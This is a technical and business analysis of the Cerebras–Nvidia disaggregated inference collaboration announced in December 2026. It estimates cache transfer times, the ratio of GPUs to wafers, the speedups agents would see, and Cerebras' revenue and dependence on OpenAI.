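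Cerebras compared the new setup only with its own earlier one, in which the wafers also handled prefill, a stage they run inefficiently. Part of the gain therefore comes from avoiding the power that prefill used on the wafers. The test does not show how many tokens per megawatt the same AMD GPUs would have produced if they had run both stages at a lower speed for each user. A data center operator choosing between GPUs alone and a combined system would need that comparison.

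The effect on time to first token is also missing. Faster prefill on the GPUs could have shortened that time, while sending the cache over the network could have lengthened it. "No loss in token generation speed" refers only to speed after output begins.

### Software for partners

Cerebras offers the same arrangement to companies that want to run it in their own data centers. It supplies a reference design for putting prefill machines and wafers on one network, and partners choose the prefill chips. There are two software packages, which differ in how much of the work Cerebras does.

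The end-to-end package is for partners who want to start quickly. It includes a program that routes requests between the two groups of machines and tracks which machines are working. An open-source engine such as vLLM or SGLang runs prefill, and Cerebras' engine runs decode. KVPortal moves the caches between them.

The other package, a software development kit (SDK) for decode only, gives partners more control. They use their own routing program and prefill engine, which they connect to Cerebras' decode engine through KVPortal. The SDK includes a simulated decode system, so developers can test their software without a wafer, and an example that connects it to an open-source routing program and prefill engine. This would suit a cloud company that already has such software for its GPUs and wants to add wafers to offer a faster service.

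Splitting requests between machines makes the software harder to build and run. Cerebras engineers described this in a November talk at QCon SF, a software conference. According to their abstract, splitting gives up to five times the throughput but makes inference "a fundamentally distributed systems problem".

In the post, Talpade names AWS, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute as partners with early access to the software, but does not report that any of them has opened a service based on it. Cerebras plans to run prefill and decode separately across hundreds of megawatts of capacity, in its own cloud and at partners, by the end of 2027. In March, it still described running both stages on its wafers as the better choice for most customers.

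Other chip companies were working on the same idea. At the Supercomputing 2026 conference in November, Intel and SambaNova, a startup that had competed with Cerebras on speed in 2024, demonstrated a system that uses Intel's D-Series GPUs for prefill and SambaNova's SN50 processors for decode. According to *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026), the system uses standard Ethernet and fits in existing air-cooled data centers. That could appeal to businesses without the liquid cooling that racks such as Helios need.

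Nvidia was still not one of Cerebras' partners for prefill. In August, The Next Web had described Cerebras as willing to work with everyone in AI hardware except Nvidia.

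## What Cerebras and Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026

On 1 December 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multiyear collaboration in a joint press release at GTC Washington, D.C., an Nvidia conference. Nvidia joined AWS and AMD as a Cerebras partner for prefill. The companies' joint engineering covers inference software and complete racks. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two*, describes the announcement as a reference design for data center operators rather than a merger or a supply contract. The announcement therefore does not indicate how many machines anyone has agreed to buy. Cerebras' shares still rose more than 19% that day, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026).

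In the release, Nvidia and Cerebras say they are addressing "the premium range of the inference market". Providers can sell the same model at several speeds and charge more for faster output, as OpenAI does with its Ultrafast mode, which runs on Cerebras systems. Racks of GPUs already serve the slower tiers at lower cost, so the wafers would add a faster tier to a data center full of Nvidia hardware.

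Sean Lie, Cerebras' chief technology officer, said in the release that inference changes with each generation of models. Reasoning models produce longer outputs, which adds decode work, and agents keep more context between steps, which makes their KV caches bigger.

### One request through the joint system

The joint system combines software from both companies. The table follows the median call from the TraceLab coding sessions, which has 119,000 tokens of history, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output. The table assumes the history is still cached.

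| Step | Hardware | Software | Work in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Whole cluster | Dynamo (Nvidia) | Find GPUs that can reuse the history |
| Prefill | GB300 NVL72 | An inference engine that works with Dynamo | Process 875 new tokens and produce the first output token |
| Cache transfer | Ethernet network | KVPortal (Cerebras) | Send keys and values to the wafers |
| Decode | CS-3 | Cerebras' decode engine | Generate the other 213 tokens |

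Dynamo receives the call, checks for cached prefixes and chooses the prefill GPUs. Voltgrid News lists cache tiering among Dynamo's functions in the joint system, so Dynamo could keep a session's history in cheaper memory while the agent runs a tool. If the history is gone from every tier, the GPUs have to process all 119,875 tokens.

Once the Nvidia GPUs have built the cache, KVPortal, which runs on them, sends it to the Cerebras machines. It uses RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), a standard for carrying RDMA transfers on Ethernet networks, so an operator can connect the two kinds of machine with Ethernet switches and doesn't need a special network. In a GPU-only cluster, Dynamo's own transfer library, NIXL, would send the cache.

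Cerebras spreads a large model over a pipeline of wafers, and each wafer needs the keys and values for the layers it runs, so the cache has to be split up and sent to many machines. With Kimi K3 on 59 wafers, the keys and values go to the 24 wafers that run full-attention layers, and the other 35 receive only the small fixed-size states. Both sides must also store keys and values in the same number format and order, or convert them on the way.

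The CS-3 systems then generate the answer token by token and return it to the agent. For Kimi K3, each decode machine that Dynamo can choose is a whole pipeline of 59 wafers, so even a large site has only a few. A fault in one wafer can also interrupt every answer in its pipeline. In the abstract for her November talk at QCon SF, Nancy Zheng, who leads inference engineering at Cerebras, listed handling failures without disrupting answers in progress as one of the main engineering challenges.

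When the agent sends its next call, the 214 tokens of output are part of the history. Their keys and values are on the wafers, where decode took place, so either the wafers send them back to the GPUs or the GPUs compute them again. Recomputing them takes little work for a typical coding agent, since it adds only 214 tokens to the next prefill, but it would take noticeable work for a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

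#### Long contexts still have to fit on the wafers

Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, said in the release that the combination provides "long-context, extremely low-latency inference". The GPUs help with long contexts by processing the prompts and storing the caches of sessions that are waiting for a tool or a user. SemiAnalysis expected in August that pairing wafers with HBM-based systems would do much to overcome the wafers' shortage of memory.

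But a split between prefill and decode leaves one part of the shortage in place. While the wafers generate an answer, they need the request's entire cache in SRAM. In the Kimi K3 example, each full-attention wafer has 28 GB for caches. At 1,000 bytes per token and layer, the number of requests with a million tokens of context that fit is

28 GB / (1,000 bytes × 1,000,000) = 28.

The pipeline needs at least 59 requests to stay full, so more than half of the wafers would be idle at any moment. Each user would still get fast output, but the system would produce far fewer tokens per megawatt than it could with shorter contexts.

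### The reference design

The reference design, which comes from Cerebras, is a blueprint that operators can copy when they build their own installations. It connects Nvidia GPUs and Cerebras systems in a single cluster and defines a network for moving KV caches quickly between them. The blueprint Talpade described in November let partners choose the prefill chips and routing software. The December design specifies GB300 racks for prefill and Dynamo for routing, while KVPortal and the decode engine still come from Cerebras.

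Operators can move GPUs between prefill for the joint system and other work as demand changes, because a GB300 rack can also run both stages of inference on its own or be used for training. For example, an operator with ten GB300 racks might use six to run prefill for the wafers and four to serve a slower, cheaper tier during working hours, when coding agents send many long prompts. At night, the operator might need only two for prefill and could use the other eight for the slower tier or overnight jobs.

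That flexibility addresses the objection about mixed workloads that Cerebras itself raised in March. James Wang, its director of product marketing, made the objection in a blog post that SiliconANGLE quoted. With a fixed number of prefill machines, an operator has to buy enough for the busiest hour and leave some idle the rest of the time. If the machines can do other work, having too many costs much less.

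But this flexibility applies only to the GPUs. If answers become longer and prompts shorter, the operator can take GPUs off prefill, but this doesn't add decode capacity on the wafers. The GPUs could decode the extra requests themselves, but much more slowly for each user. If prompts become longer, GPUs can move back to prefill, but one that has been running a different model must first load the right weights, and it starts without any useful caches. A planner that reacts to every short burst of traffic would lose much of the benefit. Zheng listed how to keep capacity interchangeable as load shifts among the design questions that mixed clusters raise.

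The two kinds of rack also need different cooling. Voltgrid News notes that the GB300 NVL72 is fully liquid-cooled, while a rack of two CS-3 systems passes 50.4 kW of its heat to water and 4.7 kW to air. Each CS-3 needs 100 liters of deionized water per minute. An operator with GB300 racks therefore can't simply put a CS-3 in an empty rack position and connect it to the same equipment.

### What exists and what is planned

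The announcement covers work at very different stages.

| Part of the collaboration | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 with CS-3 in customers' data centers | Deployments have begun |
| GB300 NVL72 with CS-3 in Cerebras Cloud | Cerebras is building it and expects to offer it in 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 with CS-4 and CS-5 | On the 2027 roadmap |
| NVLink Fusion and MGX | The companies are exploring them |
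| Separating attention from feed-forward layers | The companies are studying it, according to Faisal |

"Begun" could mean anything from installing the first racks to serving paying users. The cloud service will be easier for outsiders to test because developers can measure its speed once it opens. Cerebras expects to open it by the end of the year but has not given an exact date, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026).

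Cerebras already had most of the software. Since 14 November, it had been running a service for GPT-OSS-120B that does prefill on AMD GPUs and decode on CS-3 systems. Moving to GB300 racks changes the GPU and the routing software, but not the decode hardware or the method of sending caches. This makes the 2026 date plausible, though only a month of the year remained.

#### The 2027 machines

Both sides of the system would become faster in 2027. *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the GTC conference in Washington, describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 as combining 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The NVL72 reaches 3,600 petaFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, 3.3 times the 1,080 petaFLOPS of a GB300 rack. Cerebras's CS-4 doubles the speed of each wafer.

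Because prefill would speed up more than decode, an operator would need fewer GPU racks for the same number of wafers. Suppose ten GB300 racks are enough to keep a group of CS-3 wafers supplied. An equal number of CS-4 wafers could take on twice as many requests, so the number of Vera Rubin racks required would be

10 × 2 / 3.3 ≈ 6.

This assumes that prefill speeds up in line with the advertised computing speed, that the wafers have enough cache space for the extra requests and that the mix of requests stays the same.

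The CS-4 is also easier to connect. Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* reports that its network module supports RoCE directly and gives a three-wafer system 7.2 terabits (900 GB) per second of external bandwidth. With the CS-3, the cache may first have to pass through the server that accompanies each system. Futurum also argues that the network between wafers matters more in this generation because the wafers' memory has not grown.

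Supply may be less of a problem for Vera Rubin racks than it was for AMD's Helios in the summer. Foxconn will build nearly 500 Vera Rubin racks a month in Houston, according to *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy* (Takahashi, 2026). Even so, Cerebras and Nvidia describe the 2027 roadmap as forward-looking.

### NVLink Fusion and MGX

NVLink is the network that joins the GPUs inside an Nvidia rack. In a GB300 NVL72, 18 switch chips connect all 72 GPUs. According to Nvidia (2025), each GPU can exchange 1.8 TB per second with the others, counting both directions, for a total of about 130 TB per second across the rack. NVLink Fusion opens this network to chips from other companies. For example, d-Matrix, which makes inference chips, will use it to connect its next generation of processors to Nvidia's systems. Nvidia says NVLink Fusion helps chipmakers get from a new chip to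 a large installation faster and with less risk.

Sending caches over NVLink instead of Ethernet, the obvious use for Cerebras, would bring only a small gain unless Cerebras also found a way to move data onto the wafer faster. Even a CS-4 wafer has only a third of the external bandwidth of one GPU's NVLink connection, so the wafer would be the bottleneck.

NVLink Fusion could make a bigger difference if the companies separate attention from the feed-forward layers, as Nvidia does with its LPX racks. The GPUs would then keep the caches, and the delay of each exchange between the machines would matter far more than bandwidth. If a faster connection cut each one-way trip from 5 microseconds to 1, the limit for a single user of a model with 24 full-attention layers would rise from about 4,200 tokens per second to

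1 / (24 × 2 × 1 µs) ≈ 20,800 tokens per second,

so the exchange would no longer be the main constraint.

This split would also remove the problem with million-token contexts, because the wafers would no longer store the growing caches. Without caches, each wafer could hold two of Kimi K3's 16 GB layers, so the model's 93 layers would need 47 wafers instead of 59. Moving the attention weights to the GPUs could lower that number further. However, the GPUs would have to work on every output token, rather than finishing with a request once they had done the prefill and sent the cache. The operator would need enough GPUs to read every active user's cache at the speed of the wafers.

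MGX is Nvidia's open architecture for racks. It specifies how servers, power and cooling fit together, so that manufacturers can combine parts from different suppliers. If Cerebras built a system to this standard, operators could install wafers and GPUs in the same type of rack, with much of the same power and cooling equipment. That would simplify installation and maintenance, but wouldn't by itself make the model run faster. Cerebras would also have to fit a wafer that draws more than 20 kW, with its own power converters and water cooling, into a rack that Nvidia designed around smaller chips.

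### What the companies did not publish

The companies disclosed no financial terms, as The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026) noted on the day. They also didn't give the number of machines or name any customers, according to Faisal. Outsiders therefore have no customers to ask about the deployments that have already begun, and without a price for the hardware or the tokens, they can't estimate the cost of a token.

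Voltgrid News adds three technical figures to the list: the combined system's speed, power draw and prefill-to-decode ratio. The total power draw can't be calculated from the ratings of the individual racks alone, because it depends on the ratio. A Kimi K3 pipeline of 59 CS-3 systems draws up to 1.6 MW, so the total would be about 1.7 MW with one GB300 rack for prefill and about 2.9 MW with ten.

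The companies also gave no figure or baseline for the promised "greater throughput per megawatt". Cerebras measured a fivefold gain in November, but with AMD GPUs and a much smaller model than Kimi K3, and GeekRadar notes that the companies published no equivalent result for GB300 racks with CS-3 systems. The joint system very probably produces more tokens per megawatt than wafers that run both stages, since wafers use so much power for prefill. Whether it also produces more than GB300 racks that run both stages depends on the speed each user receives, because GPUs lose most of their throughput at high speeds.

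## Cache transfer, hardware ratios and agent speed: what decides whether the joint system pays off

No results have been published, but the specifications of the two machines allow rough estimates of how the joint system would perform. Three conditions matter most: the KV cache has to reach the wafers without using up the time that faster decode saves, the operator has to buy GPUs and wafers in a proportion that keeps both busy, and agents have to spend enough of their time generating output for faster decode to be noticeable. Figures labelled "assumed" below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

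### The size of the cache and the time to send it

Each attention layer stores keys and values in several parallel sets, called KV heads. The size of the cache is

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens,

where the 2 counts the key and the value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each of them contains.

GPT-OSS-120B, the model in Cerebras' November test, has 36 layers with 8 KV heads of dimension 64. Only 18 of the layers use full attention. The others keep just the latest 128 tokens, which takes up less than 5 MB in total. For a context of 100,000 tokens at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, the full-attention layers need

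2 × 18 × 8 × 64 × 2 × 100,000 ≈ 3.7 GB.

The CS-3's external connection carries 1.2 terabits (150 GB) per second, so the transfer takes about 25 milliseconds.

Older designs need far more. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, all with full attention, and 8 KV heads of dimension 128:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 100,000 ≈ 33 GB.

That cache takes about 220 milliseconds to send and would fill three quarters of a wafer's SRAM. When Cerebras launched this model on four wafers in 2024, the 16-bit weights left a total of 36 GB for caches, so a single request of this length would nearly have filled that space. Storing the cache at 8 bits, as Chieng assumes for Kimi K3, halves its size and transfer time.

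These times are for a cache sent through one CS-3's connection. In a pipeline, each wafer receives its share over its own connection, so an evenly split transfer would take about 12 milliseconds for GPT-OSS-120B on two wafers and 55 milliseconds for Llama on four.

The sending side can be slower. In a system for serving agents that it built with Moonshot AI, AMD (2026) measured about 42 GB per second between servers, 96% of the network link's capacity. At that rate, the two caches would take about 90 and 780 milliseconds to transfer. To use the full speed of even one CS-3 connection, the prefill machines would have to send over about four such links at once.

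### Sending the cache while prefill continues

The GPUs can send each layer's cache while they compute the next layer, as Mooncake does. The NIXL connector in vLLM fetches the cache only after prefill ends, which adds the entire transfer to the time to first token, according to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026). Talpade describes KVPortal without specifying which method it uses.

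If prefill takes time P, the transfer takes time X and the work is spread evenly over n layers, sending the cache afterwards takes P + X. Sending it layer by layer takes

the longer of P and X + (the shorter of P and X) / n.

The table applies both methods to a 100,000-token prompt, assuming one CS-3 connection and a prefill speed of 20,000 tokens per second for both models. In the second and fourth rows, the GPUs already have the cache for 99,000 of the tokens, but the wafers have none of it.

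| Model and prompt | Prefill | Total if sent afterwards | Total if sent layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, all tokens new | 5 s | 5.02 s | 5.00 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 1,000 new tokens | 50 ms | 75 ms | 51 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all tokens new | 5 s | 5.22 s | 5.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 1,000 new tokens | 50 ms | 270 ms | 220 ms |

The transfer hardly matters by either method when the prompt is completely new. Most agent calls have a long history and little new text, as in the second and fourth rows. Prefill is then too short to hide the transfer of a large cache. The GPUs could start sending the history earlier, for instance while the call waits in a queue, but it would then take up SRAM before the wafers could use it.

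### Sending the history again with every call

The transfer would be much smaller if the wafers kept the history from the previous call and received only the new part. For 1,000 new tokens, GPT-OSS-120B would need a transfer of 37 MB instead of 3.7 GB. AMD tested this method with the open model DeepSeek-R1 on two servers of its own GPUs, one for each stage. Over the first three rounds of a session, the average time to first token fell from 1.73 to 1.37 seconds. The largest reduction, 57%, came in a later round. Sending less also leaves more of the prefill server's network capacity for other requests.

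This requires the next call to go to the same decode machine. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* reports that Dynamo ignores cached prefixes when it chooses a decode machine, and that Mooncake sends the full cache with every call. Even when a simulated system kept each session on one decode machine, the history was no longer in that machine's memory for 7.6% of calls.

Removing the cache between calls is more worthwhile on wafers than on GPUs. Suppose an agent's step takes 7 seconds, of which decode takes 1. A cache that stayed on the wafer would be idle for the other 6 seconds. In the Kimi K3 example, which assumes 1,000 bytes per token and layer, a full-attention wafer has 28 GB of cache space, enough for 280 histories of 100,000 tokens. If the histories stay on the wafer between calls, the pipeline can serve 280 agents. If each history leaves as soon as its answer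 is complete, the same space could serve up to 1,960 agents, but each call would require sending 100 MB to each full-attention wafer, which takes less than a millisecond.

Very short answers create a different problem, because requests may finish faster than the connection can refill the wafers. Replacing the full 28 GB takes about 0.19 seconds, so the wafers have to wait for new caches if requests spend less time than this in decode on average. That is about 190 output tokens at 1,000 tokens per second and about 370 at 2,000. Context length doesn't change this threshold as long as caches fill the space, because longer histories take more time to send but fewer fit. The median call in the TraceLab sessions generated 214 tokens. The average is probably higher because a few calls produce very long outputs, but a service for coding agents could still come close to the connection's limit.

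QCon San Francisco's page for Zheng's talk, *Inside the Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference* (2026), describes the interconnect as quickly becoming the most critical part of such a system. The calculation suggests that this is more because many transfers compete for the same connection than because of the delay for a single user. Keeping the histories in each CS-3's 6 TB of ordinary memory would reduce traffic on the GPUs' network links, but the data would still have to go through the wafer's 150 GB/s connection.

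### Returning the new cache entries to the GPUs

After each call, the cache entries for the answer are on the wafers, but the GPUs need them to process the agent's next prompt. The GPUs can recompute them by treating the answer as new prompt text. At the assumed 20,000 tokens per second, this takes about 11 milliseconds for a 214-token answer and 100 milliseconds for a 2,000-token answer. The delay is short, but the extra work adds up over many calls. The median coding call has 875 new tokens, so recomputing a 214-token answer raises the prefill load by about a quarter, and recomputing a 2,000-token answer would more than triple it.

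The wafers could instead send the entries back. For 2,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B's entries take up 74 MB and would take about half a millisecond to send over the CS-3's connection. Llama 3.1 70B's take up 655 MB and would take about 4 milliseconds. The transfer could happen while the agent's tool runs, so the user might not notice it. However, the entries would be useless if the agent's software changed the answer before the next call, for example by removing the model's reasoning.

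GPU software can already return a cache from the decode machine to the prefill machine between turns. AiSeek's *vLLM Adds Two-Way KV Transfer* (2026) reports AWS benchmarks in which this made the first token arrive up to 1.6 times sooner with Qwen3-32B and up to 3.3 times sooner with GLM-5. Decode machines keep the entries for 480 seconds by default in case the session continues. A busy wafer pipeline needs the space again within seconds, so wafers would have to send the entries back promptly or move them to ordinary memory.

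A third approach avoids the return by sending follow-up calls straight to the decode machine that already holds the history. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) proposes this for GPUs. On wafers, it would undo much of the gain from separating prefill from decode, because prefill could again take up most of the wafers' time. They would also have to keep the history while the tool runs.

It is unclear whether the joint system returns the entries or recomputes them. Talpade describes KVPortal as moving caches "between prefill and decode engines", which would fit either method. According to *Prompt Caching*, Cerebras' existing service stores cached prompts in blocks of 128 tokens, so the GPUs might have to reprocess up to 127 old tokens even if every complete block is reused.

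Models such as Kimi K3 complicate the matter further, because most of K3's layers keep a fixed-size state that summarizes everything up to the latest token. SemiAnalysis' *AMD ATOM*, a page about AMD's inference engine, explains that software can't rebuild this state from the surrounding tokens. If it is lost, the model has to process the sequence again, from the last saved copy or from the beginning. The system also can't send only the new part, because every token changes the whole state. AMD's engine now saves copies at intervals, including some within generated answers. In one test, it reused 512 generated tokens and had to compute only two. The engine spaces the copies out because saving one every time reduced throughput by 17.5% on traffic in which no session returned.

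### How many GPUs and how many wafers

The number of machines for each stage follows from the traffic. Zheng's interview for QCon San Francisco puts the ratio of GPUs to Cerebras systems first among the design questions for such clusters. If h is the share of prompt tokens already in a cache, the two pools need

GPU racks = calls per second × prompt tokens × (1 − h) / prefill speed per rack,

wafer pipelines = calls per second × output tokens / output speed per pipeline.

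This example assumes 800 calls per second, each with a 100,000-token prompt and 500 output tokens. If a pipeline of wafers generates 100,000 tokens per second for all its users together, decode needs four pipelines. If a GB300 rack processes 1 million new tokens per second and the cached share is 95%, prefill needs four racks. The table shows how changes in the cached share affect an operator who has bought exactly those machines.

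| Cached share | New prompt tokens per second | Racks needed | Calls served per second with four racks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 million | 8 | 400 | Half of the wafers' capacity is idle |
| 95% | 4 million | 4 | 800 | Both pools are fully used |
| 97.5% | 2 million | 2 | 800 | Two racks are idle |
| 99% | 0.8 million | 0.8 | 800 | More than three racks are idle |

The required number of racks is so sensitive to the cached share of tokens because prefill handles only the uncached ones. A drop in the cached share from 95% to 90% doubles the prefill work. In the TraceLab sessions, the cached share was 95.7%, and the machines processed 5.3 times as many tokens as were new. If no cache had ever been lost, the share would have been about 99.2%. Better cache storage could therefore leave most of a prefill pool idle, even if users' behavior didn't change.

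Software changes can have an even larger effect. AMD's ATOM engine found matching prefixes in its cache but discarded about nine out of ten of them, because it had not kept the recent tokens that some layers needed to continue. According to SemiAnalysis, a fix raised the cached share from 5.6% to 96.45% on the same recording of agent traffic, which reduces the number of tokens to process by a factor of about 27. Extra memory also helps. In AMD's tests with Kimi K2.6, the cached share rose from 88.5% with one prefill server to 95.0% with two servers that each had twice the cache memory per GPU, so the uncached share fell by more than half.

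### The objection that the ratio is fixed at purchase

Xie and colleagues argue that any system with different chips for prefill and decode is "double-edged". The buyer fixes the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when ordering, but the workload changes over the five or more years that the machines run. They give two recent examples. Reasoning models made outputs longer, which increased decode work. Then agents began to reuse most of their prompts, which reduced prefill work but left decode work unchanged.

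The same concern underlies Cerebras' own remark in March that separate stages suit "large, stable workloads". A wafer that runs both stages can shift time between prompts and answers as demand changes, so nobody has to choose a ratio in advance.

Size helps because fluctuations in demand from many independent sessions partly cancel out. If a single session's demand typically varies by as much as its average, total demand varies by about 10% for 100 sessions and about 1% for 10,000. But sessions aren't fully independent. Simpson (2026) notes in *Session-Aware Agentic Inference with NVIDIA Dynamo* that an agent session can start with a large prefill and later launch several subagents, or helper agents, that run in parallel. Working hours affect all of a service's users in a region at once, and a new model or a new version of a popular coding tool can change everyone's ratio overnight.

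Moving GPUs between prefill and other work, as Nvidia proposes, handles the cases in the last two rows of the table well. It also handles the first row if the operator has four more racks doing less urgent work. Spare GPUs are cheap compared with idle wafers. If each pipeline consists of 59 CS-3 systems, as for Kimi K3, the four pipelines draw up to 6.4 MW and the four GB300 racks about 0.54 MW. For DeepSeek V4, Xie and colleagues used prices at which 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five GB300 racks. At those prices, the four pipelines would cost about as much as 49 racks. Four extra racks would add only about 8% to both the power and the cost, so a sensible operator would buy more GPUs than the average load requires.

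A shortage of decode capacity is harder to fix. If the cached share stays at 95% but the average answer grows from 500 to 1,000 tokens, decode needs eight pipelines. The four existing ones can serve only 400 calls per second, which leaves two of the GPU racks idle. The operator could use those racks for decode, but at the speeds that Xie and colleagues estimate, a 1,000-token answer would take about 10 seconds instead of half a second, too slow for customers who pay extra for speed.

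Both changes that Xie and colleagues cite push the system toward this shortage of wafers. Longer reasoning increases the wafers' work, and better caching reduces the GPUs' work. If these trends continue, a cluster that is balanced today will have too few wafers and more GPUs than it needs.

The operator can also process requests in larger batches, which gets more total output from the wafers if there is enough SRAM for the extra caches, but makes each answer slower. Better speculative decoding could produce more tokens from the same hardware. A company that keeps expanding can also correct the ratio with its next hardware order. This suits Cerebras, which plans 700 MW of data center capacity according to Talpade, better than a customer who buys a single cluster.

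*Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, a shortage of prefill capacity, by proposing that decode machines process some prompts in chunks between output tokens. GPUs have computing capacity to spare during decode, so the extra work slows them little. A wafer has much less to spare because its cores are already slower than its memory. Wafers left idle for lack of prompts could still help with prefill, since the CS-3 can run both stages, but they would use a lot of power doing so.

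### How much faster an agent becomes

An agent doesn't speed up by the same factor as decode, because it also waits for prefill and for its tools. The time for one step is

prefill + output tokens / tokens per second + tool time.

A hypothetical agent step with 1 second of prefill, 2,000 output tokens and 5 seconds of tool use takes 26 seconds (1 + 20 + 5) when decode runs at 100 tokens per second, and 7 seconds (1 + 1 + 5) at 2,000 tokens per second. Decode is 20 times as fast, but the whole step is only 3.7 times as fast. Even if decode took no time, the step would still take 6 seconds, which is 4.3 times as fast as at 100 tokens per second.

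This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the same Gene Amdahl whose company failed to build a giant chip formulated in the 1960s. If decode takes up a share d of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the total gain is

1 / (1 − d + d / s).

Here d is 20/26, or 77%. The gain depends far more on this share than on whether the wafers are 20 or 40 times as fast as GPUs. At 4,000 tokens per second, which Xie and colleagues expect from the CS-4, the step would take 6.5 seconds instead of 7.

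The table compares different kinds of step. The last three rows use the token counts of the median call in the TraceLab sessions, with 875 new prompt tokens processed at the assumed 20,000 per second. All the tool times are assumed.

| Step | At 100 tokens/s | At 2,000 tokens/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 output tokens, 1 s of prefill, 5 s of tool use | 206 s | 16 s | 12.9 times |
| 2,000 output tokens, 1 s of prefill, 5 s of tool use | 26 s | 7 s | 3.7 times |
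| 214 output tokens, 0.04 s of prefill, 1 s of tool use | 3.2 s | 1.2 s | 2.8 times |
| 214 output tokens, 0.04 s of prefill, 5 s of tool use | 7.2 s | 5.2 s | 1.4 times |
| 214 output tokens, 0.04 s of prefill, 60 s of tool use | 62.2 s | 60.2 s | 1.03 times |

Fast decode helps most when a model reasons at length before it acts, and makes almost no difference when an agent writes a short command and then waits a minute for a test program to finish.

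Cerebras has advertised a much larger gain. In a March article, it claims that a chain of 10 agent steps takes more than 30 seconds at 50 tokens per second and less than 3 at 1,200. Thirty seconds at the lower speed works out to about 150 output tokens per step, and the example includes no time for tools. If each step also took 1 second of tool use, the chain would take about 40 seconds at the lower speed and 11 at the higher one. The agent would be 3.6 times as fast, although decode is 24 times as fast.

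There is little evidence on how real agents divide their time. AMD describes the wait for tools as usually the longest part of an agent's turn and "often close to a second", but gives no breakdown for whole sessions. That description doesn't hold for every service, because at 100 tokens per second the median coding call's 214 tokens take more than two seconds to generate. If AMD is right about its own traffic, decode takes up less than half of a typical turn, and even instant decode would make that turn less than twice as fast. AMD recommends judging a system for agents by the total time within which 90% of requests finish and by its cost per token, rather than by time to first token or output speed alone. Faster output sells at a premium, which suggests that some customers disagree, but they may be using it for long reasoning or for work where a person is waiting.

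Agents can also shorten the wait for tools. AMD's system runs independent tool calls at the same time, so the agent waits only for the slowest one. If the 5-second tool wait in the first example came from two 2.5-second calls, running them together would cut the step from 26 to 23.5 seconds (10%) at 100 tokens per second, and from 7 to 4.5 seconds (36%) at 2,000. This method therefore saves a larger share of the step's time as decode gets faster.

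AMD's system also starts each tool as soon as the model has finished writing that tool's instructions, without waiting for the rest of the output. This helps slow machines more. At 100 tokens per second, a 5-second tool call can run entirely during the 20 seconds of decode if the model requests it early enough, and the step then takes 21 seconds. At 2,000 tokens per second, decode lasts only 1 second, so at least 4 seconds of the tool call remain afterward and the step takes 6 seconds or more. The wafers' speed advantage therefore falls from 3.7 times to at most 3.5 times.

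## What the deal means for the companies and their customers

When Cerebras and Nvidia announced their collaboration, Cerebras had orders worth about 27 times its expected 2026 revenue. Most of that value came from one customer, OpenAI, so Cerebras had good reason to look for new buyers.

### Cerebras before the deal

In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras through 2028. 杨 puts the contract at $10 billion in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, a Chinese report on Cerebras' shares. Cerebras (2026) put it at more than $20 billion for the same 750 MW in its first-quarter results in June.

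Huxiu's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. The warrants cost OpenAI almost nothing and could give it about 12% of the company.

Cerebras has depended on a single customer before. According to Huxiu, the Abu Dhabi company G42 provided nearly 90% of its 2024 revenue, and Cerebras withdrew an earlier plan to go public because of its foreign backing. It went public in May 2026 at $185 a share and raised $6.4 billion.

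Its current revenue is less concentrated, with OpenAI accounting for 34% in the third quarter, according to Prior (2026), in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras (NASDAQ*. Total revenue that quarter was $210.8 million, up 55% from a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) breaks this down into $141.9 million from cloud and other services, which more than tripled, and $68.9 million from hardware, down from $96.8 million. Systems that customers install in their own data centers, as the Nvidia design allows, would presumably count toward the shrinking hardware revenue.

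Cerebras also reports "core" revenue, which excludes some payments it passes on to others and doesn't subtract the cost of customers' warrants. Core revenue was $230.9 million in the third quarter, up 70%, and Cerebras expects $940 million to $960 million for all of 2026. First-quarter core revenue was $191.3 million, so if the second quarter fell between the first and the third, the fourth would have to be roughly $300 million to $340 million to meet that forecast. Cerebras lost 67 cents a share in the third quarter, largely because of $155.1 million in stock-based pay.

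Cerebras had a $26 billion backlog of signed orders at the end of the quarter, and chief executive Andrew Feldman said a significant portion came from OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). The OpenAI contract probably makes up about three quarters of the backlog, because Cerebras has delivered little of it so far. Cerebras (2026) plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027, and analysts expect about $3 billion. Even if all of that came from existing orders, more than $22 billion would remain for 2028 and later, and Cerebras would depend on OpenAI still being able to pay then.

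On 12 November Cerebras announced a cloud agreement with Microsoft, adding to its deals with Amazon and Oracle. Wheatley notes the backlog had grown by only about $1 billion since August, which did little to ease concerns that the newer deals were small. But Feldman said Microsoft had signed about a month earlier, after the quarter ended, so the $26 billion backlog probably doesn't include the Microsoft agreement. He expects the first revenue from it in the first quarter of 2027.

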